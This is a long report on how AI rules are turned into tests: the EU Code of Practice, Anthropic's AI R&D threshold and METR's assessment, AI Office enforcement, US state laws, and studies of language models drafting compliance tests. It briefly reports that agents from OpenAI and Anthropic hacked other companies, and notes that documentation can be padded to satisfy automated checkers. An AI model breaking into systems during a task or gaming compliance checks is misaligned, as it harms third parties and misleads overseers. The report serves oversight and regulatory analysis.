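The study's main limit is its selection of tests. It left out the dangerous-capability tests that developers build themselves, as well as SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluation that its own survey lists as used by OpenAI and Anthropic. The results therefore show that a company relying on these six benchmarks would have almost no evidence on three of the four specified risks, but not that companies fail to test for them. COMPL-AI, which also draws on public benchmarks, doesn't fill this gap. Developers have to write or commission tests for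 those risks, and outsiders then have no familiar score to compare the results with.

### One risk, from the Code to a company's threshold

Automating AI research is one of the subjects with no questions. The Code (Samwald et al.) lists it as a capability that can give rise to systemic risk, and includes models "autonomously creating or improving AI models" among the possible causes of loss of control. A signatory has to turn these descriptions into a measurable tier.

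Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had such a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for some time. In the 2025 version, the threshold was met if observed or projected AI progress in one year equaled two years of progress at the average pace from 2018 to 2024. The company estimated that effective training compute, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly a 1,000-fold increase in one year (35 × 35).

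This is less precise than it looks, because effective compute can't be measured directly and a projection is a forecast. The policy still has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that counts expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

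Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

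The company therefore took the measurements into account but ultimately decided based on its expectations. That is defensible for a risk where waiting for proof could mean acting too late, but a more optimistic company with the same data could have reported that its model was still below the threshold. The Code also requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so a company whose model passes the highest tier has to write the next one itself.

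### What signing the Code does

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. This confirmation is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met Article 55, according to the Code's first objective.

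Signing the Code simplifies a provider's dealings with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Other providers have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and access. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office reviews the text at least every two years.

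### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The European Commission has considerable powers to run its own tests. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. It may also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers did. A provider that knows the test questions can train its next model on them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there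 is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

Staffing is the obvious weak point. Days before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The unit can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

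*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Nemko Digital, part of a testing and certification company, reports that the Commission asked about protection against model theft, monitoring after release, the access given to outside evaluators, and what companies do about those evaluators' recommendations. These questions concern whether companies are carrying out the steps in the Code, not where they have set their limits for acceptable risk.

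Meanwhile, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office was looking into both companies. By 6 December, the Commission was assessing their replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

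Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The two companies' commitments under the Code are clearer. Signatories have promised to manage systemic risk during development as well as after release, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If the Commission opens proceedings, it may find it easier to show that a company broke those promises than that its evaluations fell short of the state of the art.

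### US laws that rely on the company's own framework

Three US states also leave the criteria to the developer, but they put more weight on publication.

| Law | Applies from | Who sees the framework | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The public | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The public | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | The public | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

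SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that includes its thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

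These laws give the public more information than the Code does. The Code's signatories publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Under these laws, a journalist can compare a company's conduct with its published promises, though companies may redact trade secrets.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to pausing at 50 successful break-ins takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by committing to "consider appropriate measures". The EU is in principle better placed to resist this, because Article 55 separately requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore argue that a company's criteria are too lax even if the company followed them, though it hasn't yet done so in public.

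### What an auditor can check

Even when the company has written the criteria, an auditor can check much of how it applied them. In the cyber example, the auditor can use the changelog and test logs to check whether the tier of 50 was in place before the model ran. The auditor can also rerun some of the tasks and read the transcripts to see whether a break-in failed because the model lacked the skill or because a tool in the test environment crashed. Finally, the auditor can confirm that the safeguards promised for the tier exist and that the person named in the framework made the decision.

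Detecting faulty tests takes more material than the Model Report is guaranteed to contain. If 10% of the recorded failures were really faulty tests, a random sample of five failure transcripts would miss all of them 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A sample of 30 would miss them all about 4% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and a private auditor should make sure its contract allows it to do the same.

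As with the 5% limit for the hiring software, an auditor can't verify that 50 is the right number, but can examine the reasons for it. If the company claims that a model scoring below 50 gives attackers little practical help, it should have evidence, such as a trial in which people attempt break-ins with and without the model. The auditor can also ask what result would have stopped the release. If nobody at the company can name one, the criterion isn't affecting the release decision, and the auditor can report that without setting its own threshold.

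Readers of an audit also need to see the evidence behind it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outsiders have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

An audit report should therefore give separate opinions on whether the company followed its criteria and whether the evidence supports those criteria. A company with a very lax cyber tier could easily get a clean opinion on the first question. The hiring company would learn more from the second opinion when choosing between two models whose developers both passed their audits.

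## Using language models to interpret the law and draft tests

The hiring company could also use a language model to extract rules from the AI Act, turn those rules into requirements and tests, or judge whether the software complies. It needs separate evidence that the model does each job well, because a model can be good at one and poor at another, and the mistakes have different consequences. If the model overlooks a duty, the traceability table lacks a row and nobody notices, whereas an engineer can see a clumsy test and correct it. If the model wrongly judges the software compliant, the company could put an unlawful product on the market.

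### Extracting rules

Schnitzer and colleagues split the high-risk articles by hand, and someone has to repeat such work whenever the law changes. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of work with a pipeline called Policy→Tests. Ordinary programs handle the mechanical steps, and language models handle those that depend on meaning.

1. Chunking: a program divides the document into pieces and records where each came from. Whole paragraphs worked best. Single sentences lost conditions stated next to them, and overlapping pieces produced the same rule several times.
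2. Clause mining (optional): a program picks out passages with signs of a duty, such as "shall", an exception or a deadline. This saves money but can lose duties that lack such signs or run over several bullet points.
3. Structured extraction: a language model fills in a form for each rule, with the party who must act, the conditions and exceptions, the required action, the harm at stake and any evidence the text names. A judge model looks for missing or conflicting entries, and a repair model makes the smallest edits that fix them.
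4. Removing duplicates: the pipeline merges rules that mean nearly the same thing.
5. Testability label: a model decides whether an objective pass/fail check exists and where the evidence would be, for example in logs, settings, data, or the system's inputs and outputs.
6. Examples: for rules that inputs and outputs can check, a model writes some prompts that should pass and others that try to provoke a violation.

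Removing duplicate rules risks losing a legal requirement. The paper's example comes from Article 10(5) of the 2024 text, on using sensitive personal data to detect bias. One extracted rule required providers to verify and document that other data would not be enough, and another required them to record why. The pipeline merged the two, but the law allows providers to use the sensitive data only if there is no suitable alternative. A company that documented a false reason could therefore pass a check on the merged rule and still break the law.

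Datla and colleagues ran the pipeline on four documents, including Microsoft's in-house standard for responsible AI.

| Document | Unique rules | Labelled testable | Testable through inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 8 to 15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (parts) | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |

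The contrast has a lot to do with drafting style. HIPAA covers particular acts, such as using genetic information to price insurance, and a tester can ask a chatbot to do that and see how it responds. Datla and colleagues turned three HIPAA rules into filters on an assistant's output. Across 60 prompts, two-thirds of them designed to get around the rules, violations fell from 34% to 5%, according to a judge model. The AI Act mostly describes processes and qualities. Microsoft's standard covers similar ground to the Act, yet the pipeline labelled three-quarters of the standard's rules testable, probably because a company writing for its own engineers can say exactly what they must produce.

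The "untestable" label is also a model's assessment of the text as written. The accuracy duty, for example, can be tested through inputs and outputs once someone has chosen a metric and a threshold. The hiring company should therefore treat the 34 "untestable" rules as unfinished work, much of which consists of decisions that no extraction tool can make.

To check the pipeline, two annotators marked each passage independently and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. On average, the annotators agreed well with each other on whether a passage contained a rule (kappa 0.83) and whether the rule was testable (kappa 0.76), but less well on whom it bound (Krippendorff's alpha 0.63, a related measure). The pipeline did much worse on the AI Act, producing a matching rule for only 11 of the 20 passages the annotators had marked, the lowest share of the four documents. The contents of its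 forms scored 0.24 out of 1 for similarity to the annotators' versions. Some of that gap may come from differences in wording, but it is hard to accept the paper's summary that the rules "closely match strong human baselines".

The paper also gives an F1 score of 0.79 for finding the right passages in the Act. With 11 passages found and nine missed, the score can be at most 22/31, or 0.71, so the simple count is the safer figure.

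Better models should narrow the gap. In a comparison of components, GPT-5 mini's forms were closer to the annotators' than the older GPT-4o mini's were (0.36 against 0.25). The judge and repair steps raised GPT-5 mini's score to 0.39, and removing duplicates lowered it to 0.36 again.

Processing the eight articles cost about $3.50 and took roughly an hour, compared with an estimated four to seven hours for experienced annotators. This saves less than a working day, and the resulting list will shape months of testing, so there is little reason to skip a careful review. Reviewers should look especially for the errors that Datla and colleagues saw repeatedly: missing qualifiers, duties assigned to the wrong party because the relevant information was in another article, and confusion between "may", "should" and "shall".

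### Generating requirements and tests

*From Regulation to Requirements* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes Reg2Req, a tool that produces requirements for software engineers. GPT-5 first decides whether each numbered paragraph of a law implies something software must do. For each paragraph it flags, GPT-5 then writes the smallest set of requirements that follows from it, with a plain-language explanation and a list of cross-references.

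Six requirements engineers labelled all 574 paragraphs of the AI Act. Compared with their labels, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 113 paragraphs as containing requirements. The published accuracy of 80.3% implies that these were nearly all its errors, and the other scores imply that it flagged about 250 paragraphs while the engineers identified about 135. Surplus requirements are safer than missing ones because a reviewer can see and delete them. Still, nearly half of the flagged paragraphs should have produced no requirements, so a reviewer would have many to delete from the 643 generated.

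The engineers rated those requirements at 4.45 out of 5 for completeness but only 3.54 for correctness. Exceptions and conditions caused many of the errors. For example, GPT-5 used one paragraph of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to derive the requirement that a system "shall respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4", which gives an engineer nothing to build or test. None of the raters had legal training, and most outputs had a single rater, so a lawyer might well find more errors.

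The explanations scored 4.94 for clarity and 3.85 for correctness. In a separate study, 25 practitioners said the explanations made them more confident in acting on the requirements. That confidence helps when the requirement is right, but a clear explanation of a wrong requirement can make an engineer less likely to question it.

The most striking results on drafting tests come from outside AI law. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (Xue, Chen and Zhang, 2026) deals with tacit regulatory knowledge, which is what experts use to interpret a rule but is not written in the rule. For example, a tester at a stock exchange knows without being told that an order has a price, a quantity and a time. The paper's method, RAFT, uses three language models to write down this knowledge from regulations and past test cases. For the list of basic elements, RAFT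 keeps only those that at least two models propose, which removes elements that a single model invented. For the notation and the conditions a testable rule must meet, it keeps everything any model proposes, because an omission would do more harm there.

A language model rewrites each regulation as IF–THEN statements, a program checks their grammar, and a test generator picks values on both sides of each limit. Under a New York Stock Exchange rule, for example, a "block" is at least 10,000 shares or stock with a market value of at least $200,000. Useful tests would include orders for 9,999 and 10,000 shares.

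The published translation of this rule also uses "Price" where the exchange wrote "market value", which can change the rule's meaning. A test generator that read "Price" as the price of one share would wrongly exclude an order for 9,000 shares at $30, worth $270,000. The translated statement is grammatical, so a person has to catch the error.

Xue and colleagues compared the generated tests with tests that financial institutions use, for rules from six exchanges. RAFT reached an average F1 of 91.7%, close to the 93.9% of three experienced testers. The same models reached only 21.9% when simply prompted to write tests. RAFT took 2.5 hours, including expert review, while the testers took 5.7. RAFT scored similarly on traffic rules (92.7%) and power grid standards (94.3%).

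These results probably won't carry over to Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. Trading rules are full of numbers, and where one is missing, someone can usually look it up. RAFT's checks rejected a rule about the "core bond trading session" as untestable because it didn't give the hours, which the exchange can supply. But nobody can look up an appropriate error rate for hiring software. The models also have few past test cases under the Act to learn from. If three models all give a 5% limit, that mainly shows that the figure is common in their training data.

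### Drafting technical documentation

Article 11 also requires providers to write a technical file. In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) turned Annex IV and the articles it refers to into a checklist of 65 questions, then tried out AI tools that look for gaps in the file. They used public IBM tutorials to assemble drafts for two systems, one for credit approval and one for predicting medical costs. The drafts lacked about half of the required information.

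GPT-3.5 rated both drafts as fully compliant. It rated the draft as answering the question about installation instructions well, even though it also described the instructions as "not explicitly mentioned". GPT-4 answered about 70% of the questions correctly. DoXpert, which retrieves the most relevant paragraphs and has GPT-4 answer only from those, answered about 82% correctly. These scores are out of date because the models are from 2023, but tying each answer to a passage is still good practice.

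The researchers then added text until DoXpert no longer flagged the gaps, which roughly doubled the length of both files. Three legal experts reviewed the result. DoXpert agreed with the majority of the experts on 97% of the questions about the credit system, but answering "yes" to every question would have agreed on 94%. The experts often disagreed with each other, with kappas between pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.46.

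A deeper problem with using such a tool as a target is that added text can be enough to satisfy it. When DoXpert reported that the credit file lacked an assessment of human oversight, the researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight, and DoXpert then accepted the file. A document checker can confirm that a file describes a stop button, but someone still has to press the button to test whether it works.

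### Judging whether a system complies

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines online tools that already offer businesses automated help with the Act. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models judge compliance from documents. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems. The excerpts covered eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and each concerned one of Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15. The prompts steered the model towards compliance in a third of the excerpts and towards some breach in the rest.

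Six people with legal training, from students to qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts. Three of them read each excerpt and rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten models scored the same excerpts, and Marino and colleagues compared each model's scores with the median of the three human scores. Bias in the table is the model's average score minus the human median, so a positive figure means the model was too lenient.

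| Model | Weighted kappa | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.15 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.11 |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.26 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 |

The weighted kappa used here penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

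κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between the scores) / (mean squared difference expected by chance).

A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median on all but seven excerpts.

The experts' agreement with one another was only 0.651, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha compares individual experts, whereas the kappa compares a model with the experts' median, which cancels out many of their individual differences. The two figures therefore don't show that Gemini judged compliance better than the lawyers did. For one credit-scoring excerpt, the experts gave 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 5 matched the median perfectly, while the experts' disagreement lowered alpha.

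As a rough estimate, if the experts' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and any two experts agree at 0.65, a fourth expert of the same quality would score about 0.72 against the median of the other three. So part of the gap between 0.651 and 0.863 comes from scoring against a median, though probably not all of it. A fair comparison would score each expert and each model against the median of the same remaining experts.

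The excerpts may also be easier for models to assess than real documentation. A language model wrote them from instructions that often specified the breach, and another model may spot these planted faults more easily than the vague or missing passages in a real company's file, though the experts gave the excerpts a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5. The experts disagreed most over Articles 10 and 15, where the law relies heavily on open-textured terms, so there may be no single right answer.

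A regulator would worry most about leniency. The o3 mini model gave higher scores than the experts' median on 54% of excerpts and lower scores on fewer than 2%. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank, but its agreement with the experts got worse on every other measure. A sterner prompt meant to correct leniency can therefore make a model strict about the wrong things. Marino and colleagues also warn that providers could tailor their documentation to get higher scores from whichever model will assess it.

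There seem to be no published AIReg-Bench results for models released in 2026. Newer models would probably do better, but scores near the top of the scale would be hard to interpret because the answer key is the median opinion of three people who often disagreed.

### Answering questions about a law that has changed

More recent evidence comes from a simpler task, answering questions about the Act. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), the consultancy regenold reports on a challenge it ran and funded. The benchmark has 110 open-ended questions. Each comes with up to five points that a correct answer must contain, and most also come with a list of provisions the answer should cite. Five purpose-built assistants competed against three general systems, two of them based on OpenAI's gpt-5.5.

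| System | All required points correct | Expected provisions cited | Few surplus citations (score) | Suitable tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 95.7% | 57.5 | 99.7% |
| gpt-5.5 with document retrieval | 89.4% | 90.5% | 53.2 | 100% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 93.9% | 83.4 | 100% |
| gpt-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 89.7% | 52.3 | 100% |
| Anonymous university entry | 62.7% | 66.0% | 68.2 | 97.3% |

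Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI were the only entrants to beat all three general systems overall, mainly because their answers were shorter and their citations more precise. gpt-5.5 was correct about as often. The weakest entry wrote fluent regulatory prose but got more than a third of the questions at least partly wrong, so a professional tone is almost no evidence that an answer is correct. Correct answers and correct citations correlated only weakly (0.18), so a lawyer has to check both.

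Some of the recorded errors are real, such as leaving out a deployer's duties when asked about a contractor that both rebrands and uses a system. Others suggest a problem with the answer key. Systems most often failed the question of whether software that only structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The correct answer in the key is a clear "no", and the judge model marked "not necessarily" as wrong. But under Article 6(3), an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so "not necessarily" is the better answer.

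Another question is about a provider that learns its system presents a risk. Under the answer key, the provider must both investigate and take corrective action. Pharos Labs' system answered that corrective action depends on non-compliance, which is close to the wording of Article 20. A human reviewer agreed with the judge model on all 50 verdicts checked, but the judge was told to apply the key without questioning it, so this agreement is not evidence that the key is right.

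The benchmark also uses the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, so it leaves out the amendment that took effect on 27 July, although testing continued until mid-August. One question concerns high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, but the relevant date for Annex III systems is now 2 December 2027. Another concerns the conditions in Article 10(5), which are now in Article 4a. An assistant that relies only on the old law can score well on such questions, and one that applies the new law may get no credit for doing so. Virgolin and colleagues disclose the cut-off and call for routine updates. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which presents another set of test questions, also notes that official corrections and additions keep arriving, and cautions against using model output in place of legal advice.

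An outdated answer is more dangerous for the hiring company than an obviously wrong one. A model trained mostly on text from before July 2026 could quote a real article accurately and still give the wrong deadline.

### A working procedure

The company should start by giving the models the current consolidated text, with its date, and instructing them to use only that text. For every rule they extract, the models should cite the provision and quote it word for word. A simple program can then check that the quotation appears in the cited provision. This catches invented and outdated provisions, but not passages the model misinterpreted or exceptions it missed elsewhere.

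At least two models from different developers should extract the rules separately. As in RAFT, the company should keep every rule that any model finds, since omissions are the worse mistake at this stage. If one model finds 40 rules, another finds 45, and 36 appear on both lists, the combined list has 49. If the models missed rules independently, the true total would be about 40 × 45 / 36 = 50. Models trained on similar text tend to miss the same things, so more than one rule is probably still missing. A better check is to have a lawyer split one article into rules by hand, without seeing the models' lists.

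When models disagree about what a rule means, a person should decide. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes treating disagreement between judge models as a sign of regulatory uncertainty for a person to resolve, instead of averaging the models' scores. At the hiring company, two models might disagree about whether a quiz on automation bias satisfies Article 14(4)(b). An average score of 3 out of 5 would hide this disagreement, which the company's lawyer needs to resolve.

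A lawyer should then sign off each rule, and a recruiter and an engineer should sign off the tests. Datla and colleagues estimate that manual extraction takes five to eight minutes per rule. At that rate, reviewing all 87 requirements on Schnitzer's list would take about 7 to 12 hours. Reviewers can suffer from automation bias too, so it is worth adding a few rules with a deliberate error, such as "may" in place of "shall", and counting how many the lawyer catches. The models can suggest metrics and test cases, but a named person should set the acceptance threshold.

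When the law changes, the company should rerun the extraction on the whole Act, because a duty can move to another article, as the conditions in Article 10(5) did. Sovrano and colleagues had to add six questions to their checklist after comparing it with the final text of the Act, including one on whether the metrics suit the system. The model may also have changed since the last run. Running the new model on the old text first shows which differences come from the model, and the lawyer should treat the rest as changes in the law.

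## Finding what was lost between law and test

The hiring company now has a traceability table with a signed-off test in nearly every row, but the tests may still miss part of what the law requires. This translation loss happens while careful people are writing the tests in good faith, before anyone tries to game them, and it happens even when the legal rule is already stated as a number.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

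In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment on this point, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* They had 52 programmers, working separately, write software that compares a car's speed with the speed limit and issues mock tickets, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on an Oxford blog. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. They all used the same data, as Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains: speeds from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and a list of speed limits. Only the instructions differed between the three groups:

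- enforce the letter of the law
- enforce the intent of the law
- follow a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy.

*Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that the letter-of-the-law group issued 498 tickets for a 66-minute drive, or about one every eight seconds, while the intent-of-the-law group issued one. The driver never went more than 10 miles per hour over the limit. Individual programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

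Part of this gap comes from the different instructions. But even a programmer who wanted only to apply the limit had to make decisions that it leaves open, such as whether each reading is a separate offence or a continuous stretch of speeding counts once, and whether a longer stretch should bring a heavier penalty. Police officers usually allow some tolerance, and at 10 miles per hour over the limit this driver would have received no tickets. Some tolerance seems reasonable, because hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly at it. Most of the students, when asked, said they would not want their own software to monitor their driving.

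One commute and a class of students can't show how much professional programmers would differ, but the students faced real decisions, and the hiring company's 5% limit raises the same ones. Suppose 1,000 suitable people apply. Of these, 950 send one application each and 50 send ten each, which makes 1,450 applications. The software rejects 30 of the people who applied once. It also rejects 100 applications from 40 of the people who applied ten times, but none of those 40 has all ten rejected. The software has then rejected 9% of applications, turned down 7% of people at least once, and left 3% of people without any interview. The company exceeds its 5% limit by either of the first two counts and meets it by the third.

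### Five ways to lose part of a duty

Omission means leaving out part of a duty because nobody knows how to measure it. The 12 online tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* covered the Act's rules on risk classification fairly consistently, but coverage dropped for data governance, robustness, cybersecurity and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. One would expect this from questionnaires, because a user can say what a system is for and the tool can look up that use in a list, but finding out whether the system is robust takes testing. COMPL-AI also lacks tests for corrigibility and explainability, though its researchers disclosed these omissions.

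Substitution replaces the property in the law with one that is easier to test. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) gives the example of a deployer that demonstrates consistent behaviour instead of the mechanisms that keep a system reliable. The hiring company could run the same 500 applications through its software on Monday and Friday, get identical recommendations, and report that the software performs consistently. If the supplier replaces the language model the following week, that result no longer applies to the software in use. Reliable operation depends on fixing the model version, watching for changes in the incoming applications, and being able to return to an earlier version. The paper attributes this substitution to the Act's psychological vocabulary, which is only partly fair, since a one-week test clearly falls short of the whole lifecycle that Article 15(1) covers.

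Narrowing means testing only the model when the duty concerns the whole system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues trace this habit to machine-learning research, where evaluations are usually meant to compare models. Suppose a melanoma model finds 95% of cancers in usable photographs. In the finished app, 10% of users with melanoma take blurred pictures, get an error message and give up. The app therefore finds 95% of the remaining 90%, or 85.5%, a drop that testing the model alone would not reveal.

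Fixing turns a case-by-case judgement into one number. In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), 15 small teams turned a passage of US bankruptcy law into an online advice tool. The passage lets a court cancel student debt if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Most federal courts ask, among other things, whether the debtor could keep up a "minimal" standard of living. Many of the law students on the teams replaced this standard with the federal poverty line, because a program can check income against a figure. Courts have cancelled the debts of people above that line, and have accepted that a minimal standard of living can include keeping a pet. All five teams that tried to make the courts' tests more precise also made them stricter, so the easiest number to code may not be a neutral summary of what judges do.

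A test ages when the law or the state of the art changes and the test isn't updated. The study of compliance checkers excluded tools that still relied on early drafts of the Act. But its own background section, published in September 2026, still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when most remaining obligations apply, although the amendment had postponed the high-risk duties in July.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

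Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they test things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence about the concept the test is named after. Several narrower kinds of validity help to assess it. A test has content validity if its tasks cover every important part of the concept, and ecological validity if they resemble real settings. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they don't simply follow scores from tests of something else.

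Suppose the hiring company gives recruiters a written quiz on automation bias. If scores rise with reading speed but have no relation to how many planted errors the recruiters catch, the quiz mostly measures reading and lacks both convergent and discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two ideas to examine 56 AI benchmarks.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest review so far. The team filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword, with a language model and then by hand, which left 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then recorded each benchmark's definition of its subject, choice of tasks, scoring method and support for its claims.

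| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Definition is contested (of benchmarks with a definition) | 47.8% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Takes its tasks only from readily available data | 12.3% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Together, the first two rows show that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers accept. Tests of alignment (a model's conformity with human aims and values) often relied on contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness". The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Another common fault is that a test also measures something irrelevant. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a set format, so a model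 can lose points for formatting on a test of reasoning.

These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.52. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer benchmarks may be better.

To test for a legal duty, an evaluator needs more than construct validity. A benchmark called "robustness" has to measure robustness as its designers define it, and that definition also has to match Article 15. A test could measure a model's tolerance for typing errors very well and still leave most of the article's requirements untested.

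### Four checks on one duty

The people who write the tests are badly placed to notice what was lost from the law. In the bankruptcy experiment, only two of the 15 teams built a tool that correctly treated fraud debts, child support and student loans as separate questions. Yet 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks decide real cases with their tool, while none of the six law students were.

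Adding a law student to the team didn't reduce the errors. One of the six mixed teams got the structure right, compared with one of the nine teams without a lawyer. The teams were students working for a few hours, so a company with more time may do better. Still, the result weakens the common-sense case for mixed teams. Buscemi and colleagues, who argue for mixed teams in *MARLA*, recognise the underlying difficulty that lawyers and engineers can't easily verify each other's work. The following checks are designed to let them do so.

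Article 15(4) requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". The hiring company's only test for this is to reword 200 applications and check that at most 2% of the recommendations change. Three change, or 1.5%, so the software passes.

To count the provisions with no test, the evaluator goes through the article phrase by phrase and writes down what the company has for each one.

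| Part of Article 15(4) | What the company has |
|---|---|
| Faults inside the system | Nothing |
| Faults and inconsistencies in its surroundings | The rewording test, which covers one kind |
| Problems from interaction with people or other systems | Nothing |
| Technical and organisational measures | A written backup plan |
| Feedback loops, if the system keeps learning after sale | Not applicable, because the software doesn't learn from use |

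Two of the five parts have no tests, although the traceability table shows a pass for the article. The evaluator has to start from the legal text, because a list of existing tests can't show which tests are missing. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), for example, turns Articles 8 to 15 into tests that run before every release and files the evidence by article, which makes the evidence for each article easy to count. But it covers seven gaps between the law and generative AI that were chosen partly because an automated check could address them, so gaps that no such check can address were excluded.

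**A lawyer can try to reconstruct the duty from the tests alone.** A lawyer who hasn't worked on the project gets a plain description of each test, with examples of a pass and a fail but without its title or article number. She then writes down the duty she thinks the test enforces. For the rewording test, she might write, "Applicants with the same qualifications must get the same recommendation, however they express themselves." That sounds more like a rule on equal treatment than one on faults. It also omits "as resilient as possible", a standard that rises as technology improves, while the test's 2% limit stays fixed.

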